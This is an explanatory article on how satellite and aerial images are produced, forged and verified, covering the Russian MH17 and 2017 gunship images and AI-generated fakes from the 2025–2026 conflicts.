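# Detecting Manipulated and Synthetic Satellite and Aerial Imagery

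## How overhead images are made and how they can be false

An overhead image is a picture of the ground taken from a satellite, an aircraft or a drone. Farmers, mapmakers and weather forecasters use these images every day. Journalists, arms inspectors, intelligence analysts and human-rights groups use them to show what happened in places they cannot visit. Their use as evidence gives people a reason to forge them, and states have done so. Russia's defense ministry, for example, presented doctored satellite pictures after flight MH17 was shot down in 2014.

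Forgery has also become easy. On July 30, 2026, Google added a button to Google Earth that drew AI-generated scenery onto a real location. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows a fake Russian missile silo that its author made with the tool, next to a real one. Google withdrew the feature the next day after noticing "people sharing screenshots of generated imagery" that appeared to break its rules, according to a statement quoted in Schenck's *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (2026).

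An international agreement to limit AI would create the same problem for pictures of data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. No organization exists to check compliance with such an agreement, but a state or activist group accusing someone of breaking it would very likely present a satellite picture, and somebody would have to decide how far to trust it. That requires some knowledge of how a genuine picture is made, which takes more steps than most people assume.

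### From the sensor to the screenshot

Most overhead images record reflected sunlight. Many satellites carry a line of detectors instead of a rectangular chip like the one in a phone (Abady, Cannas and colleagues, 2022, *Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images*). The line sweeps across the ground as the satellite moves and records long strips of pixels, which software later stitches together. Other satellites take ordinary frames that overlap. Either way, the picture covers a few moments of one day and doesn't show what was under a roof or a cloud.

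Attackers can tamper with images even on board the satellite. In 2023 the European Space Agency (ESA) invited outsiders to attack OPS-SAT, a small demonstration satellite. Thales (2023), a defense company that sells security services, reported that four of its researchers had planted malicious code, changed the camera's pictures and masked areas of their choosing while hiding their activity from ESA. The exercise shows that such an attack can work, but ESA had set the satellite up as a test bench, so the result doesn't show how exposed a commercial imaging satellite is.

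The satellite records one sharp gray image and several coarser ones, each through a filter for one range of wavelengths. On the current WorldView Legion satellites, according to Geopera's *WorldView Legion*, gray pixels are 34 cm across and color pixels 1.36 m, so one color pixel covers the same ground as sixteen gray ones. Software makes the crisp color picture that newspapers print by spreading the coarse color over the sharp gray image, a process called pan-sharpening. In such a picture, the outline of a small object is close to a measurement, but its color is partly estimated from the surroundings.

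Next the data travel by radio to a ground station. Some satellites protect this link cryptographically, but many do not. *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) examined NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites, whose unprotected signals feed a worldwide fire-alert service. An attacker near the receiving dish could override the satellite's signal with a stronger one carrying false readings, and the study showed that crafted readings would put fictitious fires into the resulting dataset. It did not test an actual transmitter. The exposed satellites it lists are mostly government weather and science missions, some launched in the 1990s, and none is a sub-meter commercial satellite. False data could also come from a rogue component on board the satellite. *Silent Subversion* (2026) points out that recognizing the satellite's transmitter by its radio characteristics cannot expose such a component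 if it sends correctly formed data.

The images then go through heavy processing. ESA describes the steps for Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites whose images are free to download. Software subtracts the signal that the detectors produce in darkness, corrects for differences in how they respond to the same light, flags dead pixels, and aligns the picture with a reference image. It then resamples each color band onto a map grid and removes the distortion caused by hills and camera angle, a correction called orthorectification. Finally, it compresses the file. Resampling blends neighboring pixels, so a value in the finished picture is generally a weighted mix of several original readings.

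According to ESA's *Products and Algorithms*, the raw data and the first two processing levels never go to users. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the picture they download with what the sensor recorded, and an insider could alter an image before anyone else had a version to check it against. The processing also makes "unaltered" hard to define. Abady and colleagues count as synthetic or manipulated any image whose content is not the direct result of a sensor observing the earth, which includes images with harmless cloud removal. When an image is used as evidence, a more useful test is whether anyone changed it outside the processing that the supplier documents.

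The supplier chooses the form in which an image is delivered. *Imagery Types*, by Vantor, the American company that runs the WorldView satellites, lists products from low-resolution browse pictures to map-ready images and large mosaics. A mosaic joins many exposures, so two neighboring buildings in it may have been photographed in different months. A full product comes with metadata. Vantor's predecessor, DigitalGlobe, listed separate files for the satellite's position, its orientation and the geometry of its camera. Delivery can also reduce the detail in an image's brightness. According to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, GeoEye-1 records 11 bits per pixel, which allows 2,048 shades. An 8-bit file allows only 256.

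Someone can also alter an image before the customer receives it. A researcher at the Federation of American Scientists bought a high-resolution image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands from a company called AeroGRID and found that someone had covered a weapon storage area with fake trees and farm fields. The editor had also drawn forest roads to meet the access roads, which would otherwise have led nowhere. AeroGRID had not disclosed any alteration to the buyer. A supplier can also withhold images, as the American company Planet did for the Middle East in spring 2026 (the Federation of American Scientists attributes this to a request from the Trump administration).

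Most readers see none of these files. They see a screenshot that has been cropped, shrunk, reduced to three color bands and compressed a second time, perhaps with arrows and a logo added. It lacks the extra bands, the orbit data and the map coordinates. Anyone with an image editor can alter it without access to a satellite or a ground station. Faking a screenshot is also easier than faking the full product, because the forger doesn't have to make four or eight color bands, the gray band and the metadata agree with one another.

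### What a pixel can show

Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. In Sentinel-2's sharpest bands, at 10 m, a data hall 200 m long and 60 m wide is a block of 20 by 6 pixels. That is enough to notice that a large building has gone up, and roughly when. A 6 m by 3 m cooler on the hall's roof covers less than a fifth of one pixel and only makes it a little lighter or darker. At 0.5 m, the hall fills 48,000 pixels and each cooler fills 12 by 6, so an analyst can count the coolers. If the color bands are at 2 m, though, each cooler's color comes from only four or five pixels.

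Low resolution also makes forgery easier. To add a whole hall to a 10 m image, a forger has to invent only 120 plausible pixels in each of the sharpest bands. Removing the hall's coolers takes almost no work because they are barely visible at that resolution.

Suppliers usually quote pixel size for a camera pointing straight down, but the camera nearly always points at a slant. LAND INFO's *Buying Optical Satellite Imagery* gives 60 degrees as a typical minimum viewing elevation, which is the satellite's angle above the horizon seen from the ground; 90 degrees is directly overhead. A lower angle makes each pixel cover more ground, brings a wall into view and shifts the roof sideways in the image. At 60 degrees, the roof of a 20 m building appears about 11.5 m from its true position, so in two unaltered pictures taken from opposite sides, the same roof can appear in places 23 m apart. Orthorectification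 with a terrain model corrects the displacement caused by hills, but an ordinary terrain model leaves out buildings, so they still lean. A roof that moves between two pictures is therefore weak evidence of tampering until someone has accounted for the viewing angles.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. The satellite sends out pulses and records the strength and phase of the echoes, and software focuses many echoes into a picture. ("Synthetic" refers to the long antenna that the satellite's motion imitates.) SAR registers shape, roughness and electrical properties, so metal coolers on a flat roof would tend to look bright, while fresh paint would hardly show. Abady and colleagues note that some radar products keep only the strength of the echo. Without the phase, an expert has less to test.

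### The kinds of falsehood

Suppose an agreement allows a state two data halls at a site, and a rival wants to prove a breach. The rival could use an image generator to make an aerial view of three halls in a desert. The result would be a synthetic image, meaning one that doesn't come from a camera exposure.

Editing a real picture of the site takes a little more care but is more convincing. The rival might copy one of the two halls and place the duplicate beside them (copy-move), paste in a hall from another picture (splicing), or have a generative model fill an empty field with one (inpainting). These are all local edits. If the host state really has built a third hall and wants to hide it, it can use a generative model to paint trees over it in the picture, much as someone did by hand at Volkel.

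An image can be misattributed without being edited. The host state could submit a genuine picture taken before the third hall was built and say it was taken last week. Software that looks for traces of AI will find none, because the picture was not made or altered with AI.

An image can also be falsely attributed to a real supplier. For example, an activist group might receive a picture of three halls with Vantor's logo in the corner and a plausible collection time, though Vantor never released it. Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026) advises readers to look for a supplier's name or watermark. A missing one is a fair reason for caution, but finding one proves little because a logo is the easiest part of the picture to copy.

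Finally, an image may be an accurate photograph of a physical decoy. For example, the host state could bolt empty metal boxes to the roof of an unused warehouse so that it looks like a working data hall and draws attention away from the real one.

Armies have long used decoys, and the war in Ukraine has produced many. Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs*, citing Britain's Ministry of Defence, describes dummy aircraft at Russian bases, painted outlines of aircraft and submarines, and warships with bow and stern painted black to look shorter. The Washington Times (2024) reported that British officials had counted painted fighters at Kirovskoe airfield in Crimea and at least twelve other bases, and that the officials said Russian helicopters regularly landed on them. A single image of a helicopter parked on a "fighter" shows that the fighter is painted, so it helps to look at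 a site more than once. A December 2026 report, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, describes a subtler arrangement in which conspicuous dummies are placed close to real weapons that are much better concealed.

Radar should expose decoys that are merely painted, but other decoys can fool it. Ukrainian military intelligence has seen more false positives in its radar images of high-value targets and blames a new generation of Russian decoys, according to *Le renseignement militaire ukrainien sollicite Iceye face aux nouveaux leurres radar russes* (Intelligence Online, 2026). Decoys can also be inexpensive: *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the price of inflatable jets and tanks from Chinese factories at a few hundred dollars. It is unknown whether anyone would fake a data hall as readily. A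 convincing one would need power lines, traffic and waste heat as well as boxes on a roof, and it would have to hold up for months. Pictures of decoys can also be fake. Soar Atlas reported in March 2026 that a viral picture of painted decoy planes was AI-generated. The existence of real decoys made the picture easier to believe.

### Four separate questions

People who ask whether an image is "real" are usually asking several questions whose answers can differ: whether anyone changed the file after the supplier released it, whether the stated sensor took the image, whether the date and place are right, and whether the caption's interpretation of the scene is correct.

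| Kind of falsehood | File unchanged? | Stated sensor? | Date and place right? | Caption right about the scene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic image | Possibly, since its creation | No | No exposure to date or place | No support from the image |
| Local edit | No | Yes, for the rest of the picture | Possibly | Wrong where the edit matters |
| Misattributed image | Possibly | Possibly | Usually the false part | Usually wrong as a result |
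| Impersonated supplier | No genuine release to compare | No, or unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| Physical decoy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A wholly synthetic file may be unaltered since it was made, so an intact file doesn't prove that a camera took the image. An altered file isn't necessarily misleading, either. An honest journalist who crops a satellite picture and adds an arrow has changed the file, but the picture may still be right about everything that matters. A digital signature from the supplier can help establish whether a camera took the image and whether the file has been altered. It may also protect the stated date and coordinates, but it can't show whether the caption is true.

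An authentic image can support a false accusation if its caption is wrong. For example, a verification body might receive an unaltered image directly from the supplier, taken by the stated satellite, with the correct date and coordinates. The image shows forty new coolers on the roof of a large windowless building. The caption reads "undeclared AI data center", but the building is a cold store for fruit.

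A photograph taken on the ground raised a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Was There a U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accident At a Dutch Air Base?* examined an image from a 2022 briefing at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, that appeared to show the aftermath of a nuclear weapons accident. The article warned early on that it might show an exercise. A Pentagon spokesperson later said that it did, but declined to comment on whether it was taken at Volkel, the Dutch base. The photograph was genuine, but only someone who knew what the people in it were doing could explain it, and here that was the government whose weapons were in question.

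## Official Russian forgeries: the MH17 images and the 2017 gunship pictures

On July 17, 2014, a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army in the area, and each side blamed the other. Four days later, Lieutenant-General Andrey Kartapolov blamed Ukraine at a Russian Ministry of Defense press conference and showed six satellite pictures. The captions below come from *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense*, a May 2015 report by Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public sources.

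| Stated date and time | Place | What the ministry said was there |
|---|---|---|
| July 14, 11:31 | 8 km northwest of Luhansk | A Buk launcher and two loading vehicles |
| July 14, 11:40 | 5 km north of Donetsk | Two radars and other equipment |
| July 14, 11:40 | A base north of Donetsk | A Buk launcher and about 60 other pieces of equipment |
| July 17, 11:32 | The same base | No launcher |
| July 17, 11:32 | A field south of Zaroshchenske, 50 km east of Donetsk | A Buk battery |
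| July 18, 11:39 | The same field | No battery |

A Buk is a tracked vehicle that fires anti-aircraft missiles. The ministry argued that a Ukrainian Buk had left its base by the day of the crash, that a Buk battery stood within range of the airliner a few hours before it came down, and that the battery had gone by the next day.

Ukraine's security service called the pictures fakes at the end of July. The ministry replied on August 1 with a rebuttal and a larger copy of the field picture, and later described its images as "absolutely accurate in terms of the location and time". It did not answer a request for comment on the Bellingcat report (Bodner's *Russia's Defense Ministry Doctored MH17 Satellite Images* (2015)). By February 2016 a spokesman was saying that "bloggers and experts" had repeatedly debunked Bellingcat's work (Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry rejects new MH17 report by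 Bellingcat* (2016)).

### Error level analysis and its critics

Bellingcat claimed that someone had edited the pictures and that their dates were wrong. For the first claim, it relied mainly on error level analysis, a method for detecting uneven compression in JPEG files.

JPEG saves space by rounding. The software cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. With a step of 10, a strength of 37 becomes 40. If someone saves the file again with the same step, 40 stays at 40. Parts of the picture that have already been rounded therefore change little, while newly added parts change more.

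In error level analysis, an analyst resaves the suspect file at a known quality, subtracts the new copy from the old one pixel by pixel, and brightens the result until the differences are visible. If one patch is bright and its surroundings are dark, someone may have pasted the patch in after the rest of the picture had been saved several times.

A patch can also glow for other reasons. Sharp edges contain strong fine patterns, so they change more when resaved, even in an untouched photograph. A smooth white cloud contains almost none and stays dark. The forger also has to save the finished picture, which rounds the pasted patch at least once and shrinks the difference. The analyst has to judge how bright a cloud or a truck should look because the method gives no figure for it.

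In the July 17 picture of the base, Bellingcat marked five areas with unusual error levels and attributed two of them to labels and a strip along the bottom. The cloud on the right looked suspicious because its error level differed from that of the ground even though its outlines were sharp. As a control, Bellingcat ran the same analysis on a Google Earth picture of a similar cloud and found no such difference, but one picture with a different processing history is a weak control. Bellingcat was also inconsistent about the cloud on the left. In the detailed analysis, it called the cloud's darkness innocuous and probably due to a brightness adjustment, but in the summary it said that someone had very probably added clouds on both sides.

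In the field picture, the squares around the vehicles had higher error levels than the soil. Vehicles in the ministry's radar picture did not stand out this way, so Bellingcat concluded that someone had very probably altered the ground or the vehicles. Both July 17 pictures also had Adobe Photoshop CS5 listed in their metadata.

On June 3, 2015, the German magazine Der Spiegel published an interview with the image analyst Jens Kriese under a headline about Bellingcat reading tea leaves (date and headline from Krautland News, 2015). Kriese called error level analysis a hobbyist's method, "subjective and not based entirely on science", because its results always depend on interpretation. Kriese said the traces of Photoshop proved nothing, since the ministry had to use some program to add frames and text for its presentation, and the odd error levels could come from that work or from saving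 the file several times. These remarks appear in a news article reposted as Ballingcat Moses' *Reading tea leaves* (2015), on a blog hostile to Bellingcat. The article also quotes Neal Krawetz, founder of the website Bellingcat used for the analysis, complaining that Bellingcat had used the tool incorrectly. A Russian blogger reportedly ran the method on pictures known to be unedited and found uneven compression there too.

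The objection about Photoshop is right, because labeling a satellite picture also leaves traces of editing software. But Kriese also told Der Spiegel that there was no way of knowing whether the pictures showed what Moscow claimed.

### The Tungstène analysis

In July 2016, four researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, an American graduate school, tried again with better software (Dill, Lewis and colleagues, 2016). They used Tungstène, a commercial suite of the kind available to police and intelligence agencies. Its filters map different properties of a file, including compression, photographic noise, sharpness and repeated pixels, so an edit that escapes one filter might show up in another.

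In the base picture, filters measuring rounding, compression and noise all set the left-hand cloud apart from the ground. The researchers judged that someone had almost certainly altered or added that cloud and had more than likely altered the one on the right. Bellingcat, in its detailed analysis, had instead suspected the right-hand cloud and not the left. The filter for repeated pixels also found many matches in the right-hand cloud, but the researchers acknowledged that the pixels might match simply because they were so white. The only motive they could think of for adding a cloud was to hide ground features that would reveal the date.

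On the noise map of the field picture, the launchers looked more like the labels than like the surrounding ground. In the enlarged boxes the ministry had placed beside the main picture, the launchers looked unaltered, but the ground around them contained unusually similar pixels. The researchers suggested that someone may have pasted in a real picture of two Buks from elsewhere and copied patches of field around the vehicles to hide the join. Alternatively, someone may have only sharpened the launchers to make them easier to see.

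Blurring is another possible innocent explanation. Dill and colleagues report that the ministry said it had blurred the field to conceal how sharp its satellite's images were. If it blurred only the ground, the vehicles would stand out on maps of noise and sharpness, and probably in error level analysis too. Blurring would not explain every result, such as the similar pixels in the enlarged boxes, but it weakens the most striking ones as evidence of forgery.

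The researchers acknowledged that repeated saving had destroyed much of the information in the files, and they warned against drawing firm conclusions from the repeated-pixel filter on such a small, coarse patch. They still concluded that the alterations were heavy enough to strip both pictures of credibility as evidence, and they asked Russia to give investigators the originals. This claim is more modest than one of forgery and easier to defend, because any alteration to the launchers makes the picture poor evidence that they were there.

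Critics attacked this analysis too. Krawetz called it "outright fraud" in a Twitter exchange quoted by Parry (2016), in *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report*. Roger Cozien, who designed Tungstène, made a more useful point in an interview with Time magazine. He said that the filters detect anomalies, some of them caused by a bad resave or a particular camera, and that the software "does not know what is an alteration or a manipulation". The operator has to decide. Cozien was apparently describing the software in general, but the journalist Robert Parry applied the warning to the Middlebury team and added that buying a license had not made them forensic experts (Parry (2016), in *MH-17*).

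### A second picture from the same morning

Bellingcat asked its readers for money and bought a picture of the base that DigitalGlobe, Vantor's predecessor, had taken on July 17, 2014, at 11:08 local time. The ministry's picture was labeled 11:32, with no time zone. That would put it 24 minutes after DigitalGlobe's if the label used Ukrainian time, or 36 minutes before if it used Moscow time, which was an hour ahead. Two genuine pictures taken that close together should show nearly the same scene.

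Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* lists five discrepancies between the purchased picture and the ministry's three pictures of the base and its radars, then checks dated Google Earth images for matches.

| Feature | Ministry's pictures | DigitalGlobe, July 17 | Google Earth on other dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buk launcher and vehicles near it | Missing on "July 17" | In place | In place before and after |
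| Other vehicles in the yard | One arrangement | A different arrangement | Ministry's arrangement in April and May; DigitalGlobe's on July 2 and 21 |
| Vegetation | Standing on "July 14", with a gap cut through it | Cleared | No gap on May 30; gap on June 19; cleared by July 2 |
| Grass | Large worn patches | No such patches | Nearly the same patches on May 30; none on July 2 or 21 |
| Field near the radars | No plow marks | Plow marks | No marks on May 30; marks before and after July 17 |

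The vegetation gives the tightest limits in this table. The gap was cut after May 30 and the whole strip was cleared before July 2, so the ministry's picture must have been taken between those dates. The worn grass and the unplowed field fit the early part of that period. Bellingcat's May report had already narrowed the range further using a vehicle that was leaking fluid, probably oil. The vehicle had no pool beside it on May 30. The pool is small in the ministry's "July 14" picture, larger in its "July 17" picture, and larger still in the Google Earth image of June 19. The ministry seems to have put its two pictures of the yard in the right order but dated them about a month late.

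A June date explains the bushes and grass in the ministry's picture, but not the missing launcher. Every other image in Bellingcat's comparison, from May 30 to late July, shows the launcher in the same spot. Either the crew drove it away briefly in June and returned it to that spot, or someone erased it from the picture. The empty space does not stand out in Bellingcat's error level map, and neither of its reports establishes which happened.

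The launcher is very unlikely to have left on July 17 itself. Photographs taken on the ground and posted later that year show it damaged, with rusty tracks. According to Bellingcat, separatists were besieging the base, and on July 16 they captured two soldiers who had gone to buy supplies in the nearby town. To move the launcher the next day, a crew would have had to take a conspicuous armored vehicle past the same separatists and back to its parking place unnoticed.

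Charles Wood, a forensic analyst, had objected to the May report partly because it relied on the dates in Google Earth. The purchased picture resolves much of this objection because it has its own catalog number and collection time, and it contradicts the ministry's July 17 picture without relying on Google Earth. It is weaker evidence against the two July 14 pictures, since workers could in principle have cleared bushes and plowed a field in three days. To rule that out, Bellingcat still needed the Google Earth image of July 2.

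Bellingcat also argued that the false dates could not be a mistake, because the ministry had stood by the dates after others challenged them. That is weak evidence of intent, since organizations often defend honest errors. The stronger evidence is that the errors affected several pictures and all supported the accusation against Ukraine.

### What prosecutors and judges found

DigitalGlobe's picture covered the base near Donetsk but not the field at Zaroshchenske, where the ministry said the battery that supposedly fired the missile had been. The international criminal investigation examined both places, and Dutch prosecutors presented the results in court on June 9, 2020 (Dutch Public Prosecution Service, *Alternative scenarios*, 2020).

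At the investigators' request, ESA supplied a picture of the base from July 17 in which the supposedly missing launcher is still there. Investigators also found the launcher in the same place in several images taken between May 30 and September 3, with its upper part turned at the same 45-degree angle each time. They matched it to a close-up photograph showing its damage and rust. According to the prosecutors, the Ukrainian army had abandoned the base in early July, leaving the broken launcher behind, and separatists then took over the base. Bellingcat's account conflicts with this, saying that Ukrainian soldiers were still holding out there in mid-July. On either account, a Ukrainian crew is very unlikely to have driven the launcher away on the day of the crash.

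A Google Earth image of the field from July 16 shows plowed or otherwise disturbed ground, but the same ground is untouched in the ministry's "July 17" picture. ESA reported almost complete cloud over the area for several days from July 17, and the Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute concluded that the clear picture of an empty field could not date from July 18 because there was heavy cloud that day. DigitalGlobe did photograph the base on the morning of July 17, but the base is in a different area, north of Donetsk. The satellite tracker Marco Langbroek found that one of the field pictures did not seem to fit the orbit of the Russian satellite he checked, though he also urges readers of his blog to take the criticism of Bellingcat's photo forensics seriously (SatTrackCam, 2016).

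A Buk launch can set a dry field on fire, and the heavy launcher leaves tracks in soft ground. Neither ESA nor the investigators found any such marks at Zaroshchenske in images from July 21. In a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi, a dark triangular patch and tracks more than three meters wide appeared between July 16 and July 20 or 21. The court later found that the missile was launched from that field.

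Prosecutors also had phone calls intercepted in June 2015, in which a separatist commander said that his side had held Zaroshchenske at the time and that nobody had fired from it. Parry had argued that Russia had no reason to doctor pictures, because Dutch military intelligence had reported powerful Ukrainian anti-aircraft systems in eastern Ukraine. But the presence of such systems in the region does not show that there was a Buk at Zaroshchenske. The prosecutors said that MH17 was out of range of all the fixed Buk sites known to Dutch military intelligence, although they acknowledged that the launchers are mobile.

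From October 2015 the investigators repeatedly asked Russia for the original image files. Russia had supplied only low-resolution copies, which the prosecutors said could not be analyzed further. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data* reports that Russia also failed to produce other satellite images of the region from July 14 to 18. In March 2020, a week before the trial opened, the Russian authorities replied that they had not kept the two field pictures because they do not keep images with more than 60% cloud. They put the cloud cover at up to 90% on July 17 and more than 90% on July 18. They did not comment on the pictures of the base.

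The ministry's July 17 field picture covers only about 800 by 540 m, so a mostly cloudy image could have shown the field through a gap, but the gap would have had to open over the same field on two successive days. The ministry evidently had the pictures on July 21, when it showed them to the world's press as evidence about the deaths of 298 people, so it is hard to see why a routine storage rule would have applied to them afterward.

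On November 17, 2022, the judges said in a summary of their verdict that material from the Russian authorities had "repeatedly turned out to be forged or revealed clear signs of tampering" (The Hague District Court, *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*, 2022). They were explaining why they gave less weight to an expert from Almaz-Antey, the state-owned company that makes the Buk and that also placed the launch near Zaroshchenske. The judges rejected the Zaroshchenske theory, but the summary does not mention the satellite pictures and should not be cited as a specific ruling on them.

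### The 2017 gunship pictures

Three years later, the same ministry published images that were much easier to investigate. On November 14, 2017, it posted black-and-white aerial pictures on Twitter and Facebook, in Russian, Arabic and English, and called them "irrefutable evidence" that the United States was protecting fighters of the Islamic State (ISIS). According to The Moscow Times (2017), the ministry said Russian drones had filmed the convoys in the pictures near the Syria-Iraq border on November 9.

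Twitter users and the Conflict Intelligence Team, a Russian investigative group, soon recognized one picture as a still from a promotional video for *AC-130 Gunship Simulator*, a mobile game in which the player fires at ground targets from an American aircraft. Bellingcat's *The Russian Ministry of Defence Publishes Screenshots of Computer Games as Evidence* (2017) compared the two side by side and found them identical. The ministry's cropped version still showed part of a notice describing the scene as development footage. The video had been online since March 2015, according to EA WorldView's *Russian Defense Ministry turns to “AC-130 Gunship Simulator” to make its point*.

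The remaining pictures were misattributed images from videos of the Iraqi air force bombing ISIS in 2016, one of them near Fallujah. Global Voices' *Video Games Are the Latest Additions to Russian Infowarfare* (2017) counts four of these; The Moscow Times counts three. The still from the video game was not a photograph, but no generative model had made it either, so software trained to recognize AI-generated pictures could not be expected to flag it.

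The ministry deleted the posts, blamed a civilian employee and published new "irrefutable evidence" the same day (Meduza's *Russia's Defense Ministry blames a civilian employee for tweeting a videogame screenshot* (2017)). It stood by the accusation. Carelessness by one employee is a less convincing explanation for a whole set of pictures than for a stray screenshot, and every picture that investigators traced came from somewhere else. Earlier, in a documentary by the American director Oliver Stone, President Vladimir Putin had presented a video as showing Russian forces in Syria. It was old footage of American forces in Afghanistan, and the Kremlin said the Defense Ministry had provided it.

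Finding a picture's source is about the most conclusive way to expose a forgery, because anyone can compare the two versions. It works only if the forger copied something public, so a newly generated image of a convoy would have had no original to find.

### Why the comparisons held up

Critics of the MH17 work mostly attacked the pixel analysis, and they seriously weakened it. Compression, noise and sharpness all change when someone labels, blurs or resaves a picture, and the ministry had openly done at least some of this. Tungstène was more capable than the free website, but its users had to work from the same degraded files, and the two teams disagreed about which cloud looked more suspicious.

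None of those objections explains how a strip of bushes that was gone by July 2 could be standing on July 14. Resaving a file doesn't add bushes or remove plow marks. These features are also large enough to see in a poor copy, so the ministry's low-resolution files hampered the comparison much less than they hampered the filters. Other people could also repeat the comparison with their own images, as ESA and the prosecutors did, without trusting Bellingcat's judgment or software.

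There is very strong evidence that the ministry gave false dates, and suggestive evidence, including the vanished launcher, that someone also edited the contents of the images. It is still unknown whether anyone pasted two Buks into the field at Zaroshchenske. The original files would probably settle that, but Russia says it did not keep them.

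## Fake and disputed satellite images in conflicts since 2022

Russia's Defense Ministry presented its MH17 pictures at a press conference, but most of the known fakes from more recent wars spread on social media, often from untraced accounts. Many come from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, in which Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, Gulf states and American bases. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* cites a New York Times count of more than 110 separate AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks. The count includes all kinds of footage, not just satellite pictures.

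### A radar in the wrong country

On the first day of the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had "completely destroyed" an American early-warning radar in Qatar. The Tehran Times, a state-linked English-language newspaper, relayed the announcement on X without a picture, according to Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*. The newspaper also posted two satellite images that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after the strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports more than 950,000 views for that post. The doctored picture drew millions of views as it spread in several languages, according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times.

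The pictures showed the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, not Qatar. DW matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture of the base dated February 10, 2025. The "after" image was an AI-altered version of the same picture, with some buildings changed in shape. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, also noticed extra buildings at the top and bottom of the frame. BBC Verify found three vehicles parked in exactly the same spots in the genuine 2025 image and in the supposed aftermath a year later. Google's detector also found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output, so someone had generated or edited at least part of the picture with one of those tools.

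The parked vehicles are good evidence because anyone can check them against Google Earth without special software. They also suggest that the forger gave an image generator a real picture and asked it to show destruction, and that the generator added rubble but left the vehicles where they had been in 2025.

Iran did hit the base in Bahrain. Beaule, Charalambous and Inal (2026), in *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck*, reviewed satellite images of the damage and a video that appears to show a drone striking a radome, the dome that protects an antenna, on February 28. The real damage differs in detail from the damage in the fake. Iran also seems to have hit the radar in Qatar. Sam Lair, a researcher at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, examined a satellite image from March 3 and identified debris from the radar's northeastern face and water left by firefighters. Bordeaux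 and Mezzofiore, in *Radar bases housing key US missile interceptor hit*, reported the same damage for CNN, but they also relied on Lair, so their report is not independent confirmation.

The Tehran Times had therefore published an image showing invented damage to one site that Iran had hit, with a caption about another site that Iran had probably also hit. Judging by the March 3 image, "completely destroyed" was an exaggeration.

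A different fake of the same radar appeared on X on March 3. It showed a building with a single octagonal antenna, whereas the real radar has three circular ones on a much larger rectangular building. Thompson identified the fake by comparing it with Google Maps and with an artist's drawing published before construction. As Thompson noted, no American or Qatari official had yet confirmed a strike. But the genuine image that Lair analyzed dates from the same day, so anyone who took the debunking as proof that nothing had happened would have been wrong.

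### Burning oil and a stolen logo

MizarVision is a Shanghai company that analyzes satellite images and publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat. In January 2026 someone opened an X account in its name, copied its logo and gave the account's location as "Chinatown, Portland". According to DW, the account added MizarVision's watermark to several images, including a black-and-white picture it posted of smoke rising from the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar.

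The storage tanks match the real layout in Google Earth. But the smoke plumes look alike and are all at nearly the same stage, so DW concluded that someone had cloned them. Fires that start at different times and burn different amounts of fuel would not normally look so similar. The heavy black-and-white filter would have hidden any color mismatch between the smoke and the ground. MizarVision had warned in February that every account using its name on X was an impostor, and the fake account has since disappeared.

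DW examined another picture of supposedly burning Qatari oil fields, this one showing the whole Persian Gulf. The fires and smoke looked wrong for that height, and the logo of Gemini, Google's AI system, was still in the lower right corner. The detection tool ImageWhisperer rated the image as likely AI-generated with 73% confidence, but DW warned that such tools are known to raise false alarms. The logo is much better evidence than the score. As in Bahrain, the picture was linked to a real event, since Iranian missiles had targeted Qatar's natural gas facilities.

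Some fake images do not appear to show a real site. On April 8 and 9, users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads shared a picture of burning buildings in a desert, captioned as the latest state of "the US Base in Kuwait". Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* compared the layout with Ali Al Salem Air Base, where an Iranian attack had reportedly injured 15 Americans, and with other American bases in the country, and found no match. The picture carried a SynthID watermark, which cannot distinguish a wholly synthetic image from an edited one, but Full Fact concluded from the layout that the whole scene was probably synthetic.

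Another AI-generated picture seemed to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed a painted outline of an aircraft while Iran kept its real planes elsewhere. The coordinates printed on the picture were gibberish, according to the AFP report.

### Craters and soot in India

AI-generated satellite images appeared before the Iran war, although BBC Verify describes them as a new feature of that war. After India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, supporters of both sides posted satellite images of the damage their armies had supposedly done. Pham (2025) examined several of them for France 24.

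One image, viewed more than a million times on X, showed two craters at India's Adampur air base. Pro-Pakistan accounts presented them as proof that Pakistan had destroyed an S-400 air-defense battery there. Another image showed six craters on the runway and nearby buildings at Jammu. Open-source analysts, including Damien Symon, identified both images as edited. Pham compared them with Sentinel-2 images from May 11, after the ceasefire, and found no craters at either site.

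Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels limit what this comparison can rule out. Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported craters 13 feet (4 m) wide beside a radar in Jordan during the Iran war. A crater that size would cover about an eighth of one pixel and could easily escape notice. The May 11 pictures are therefore good evidence against large craters like those a forger might paint on a runway, but weak evidence that no weapon landed.

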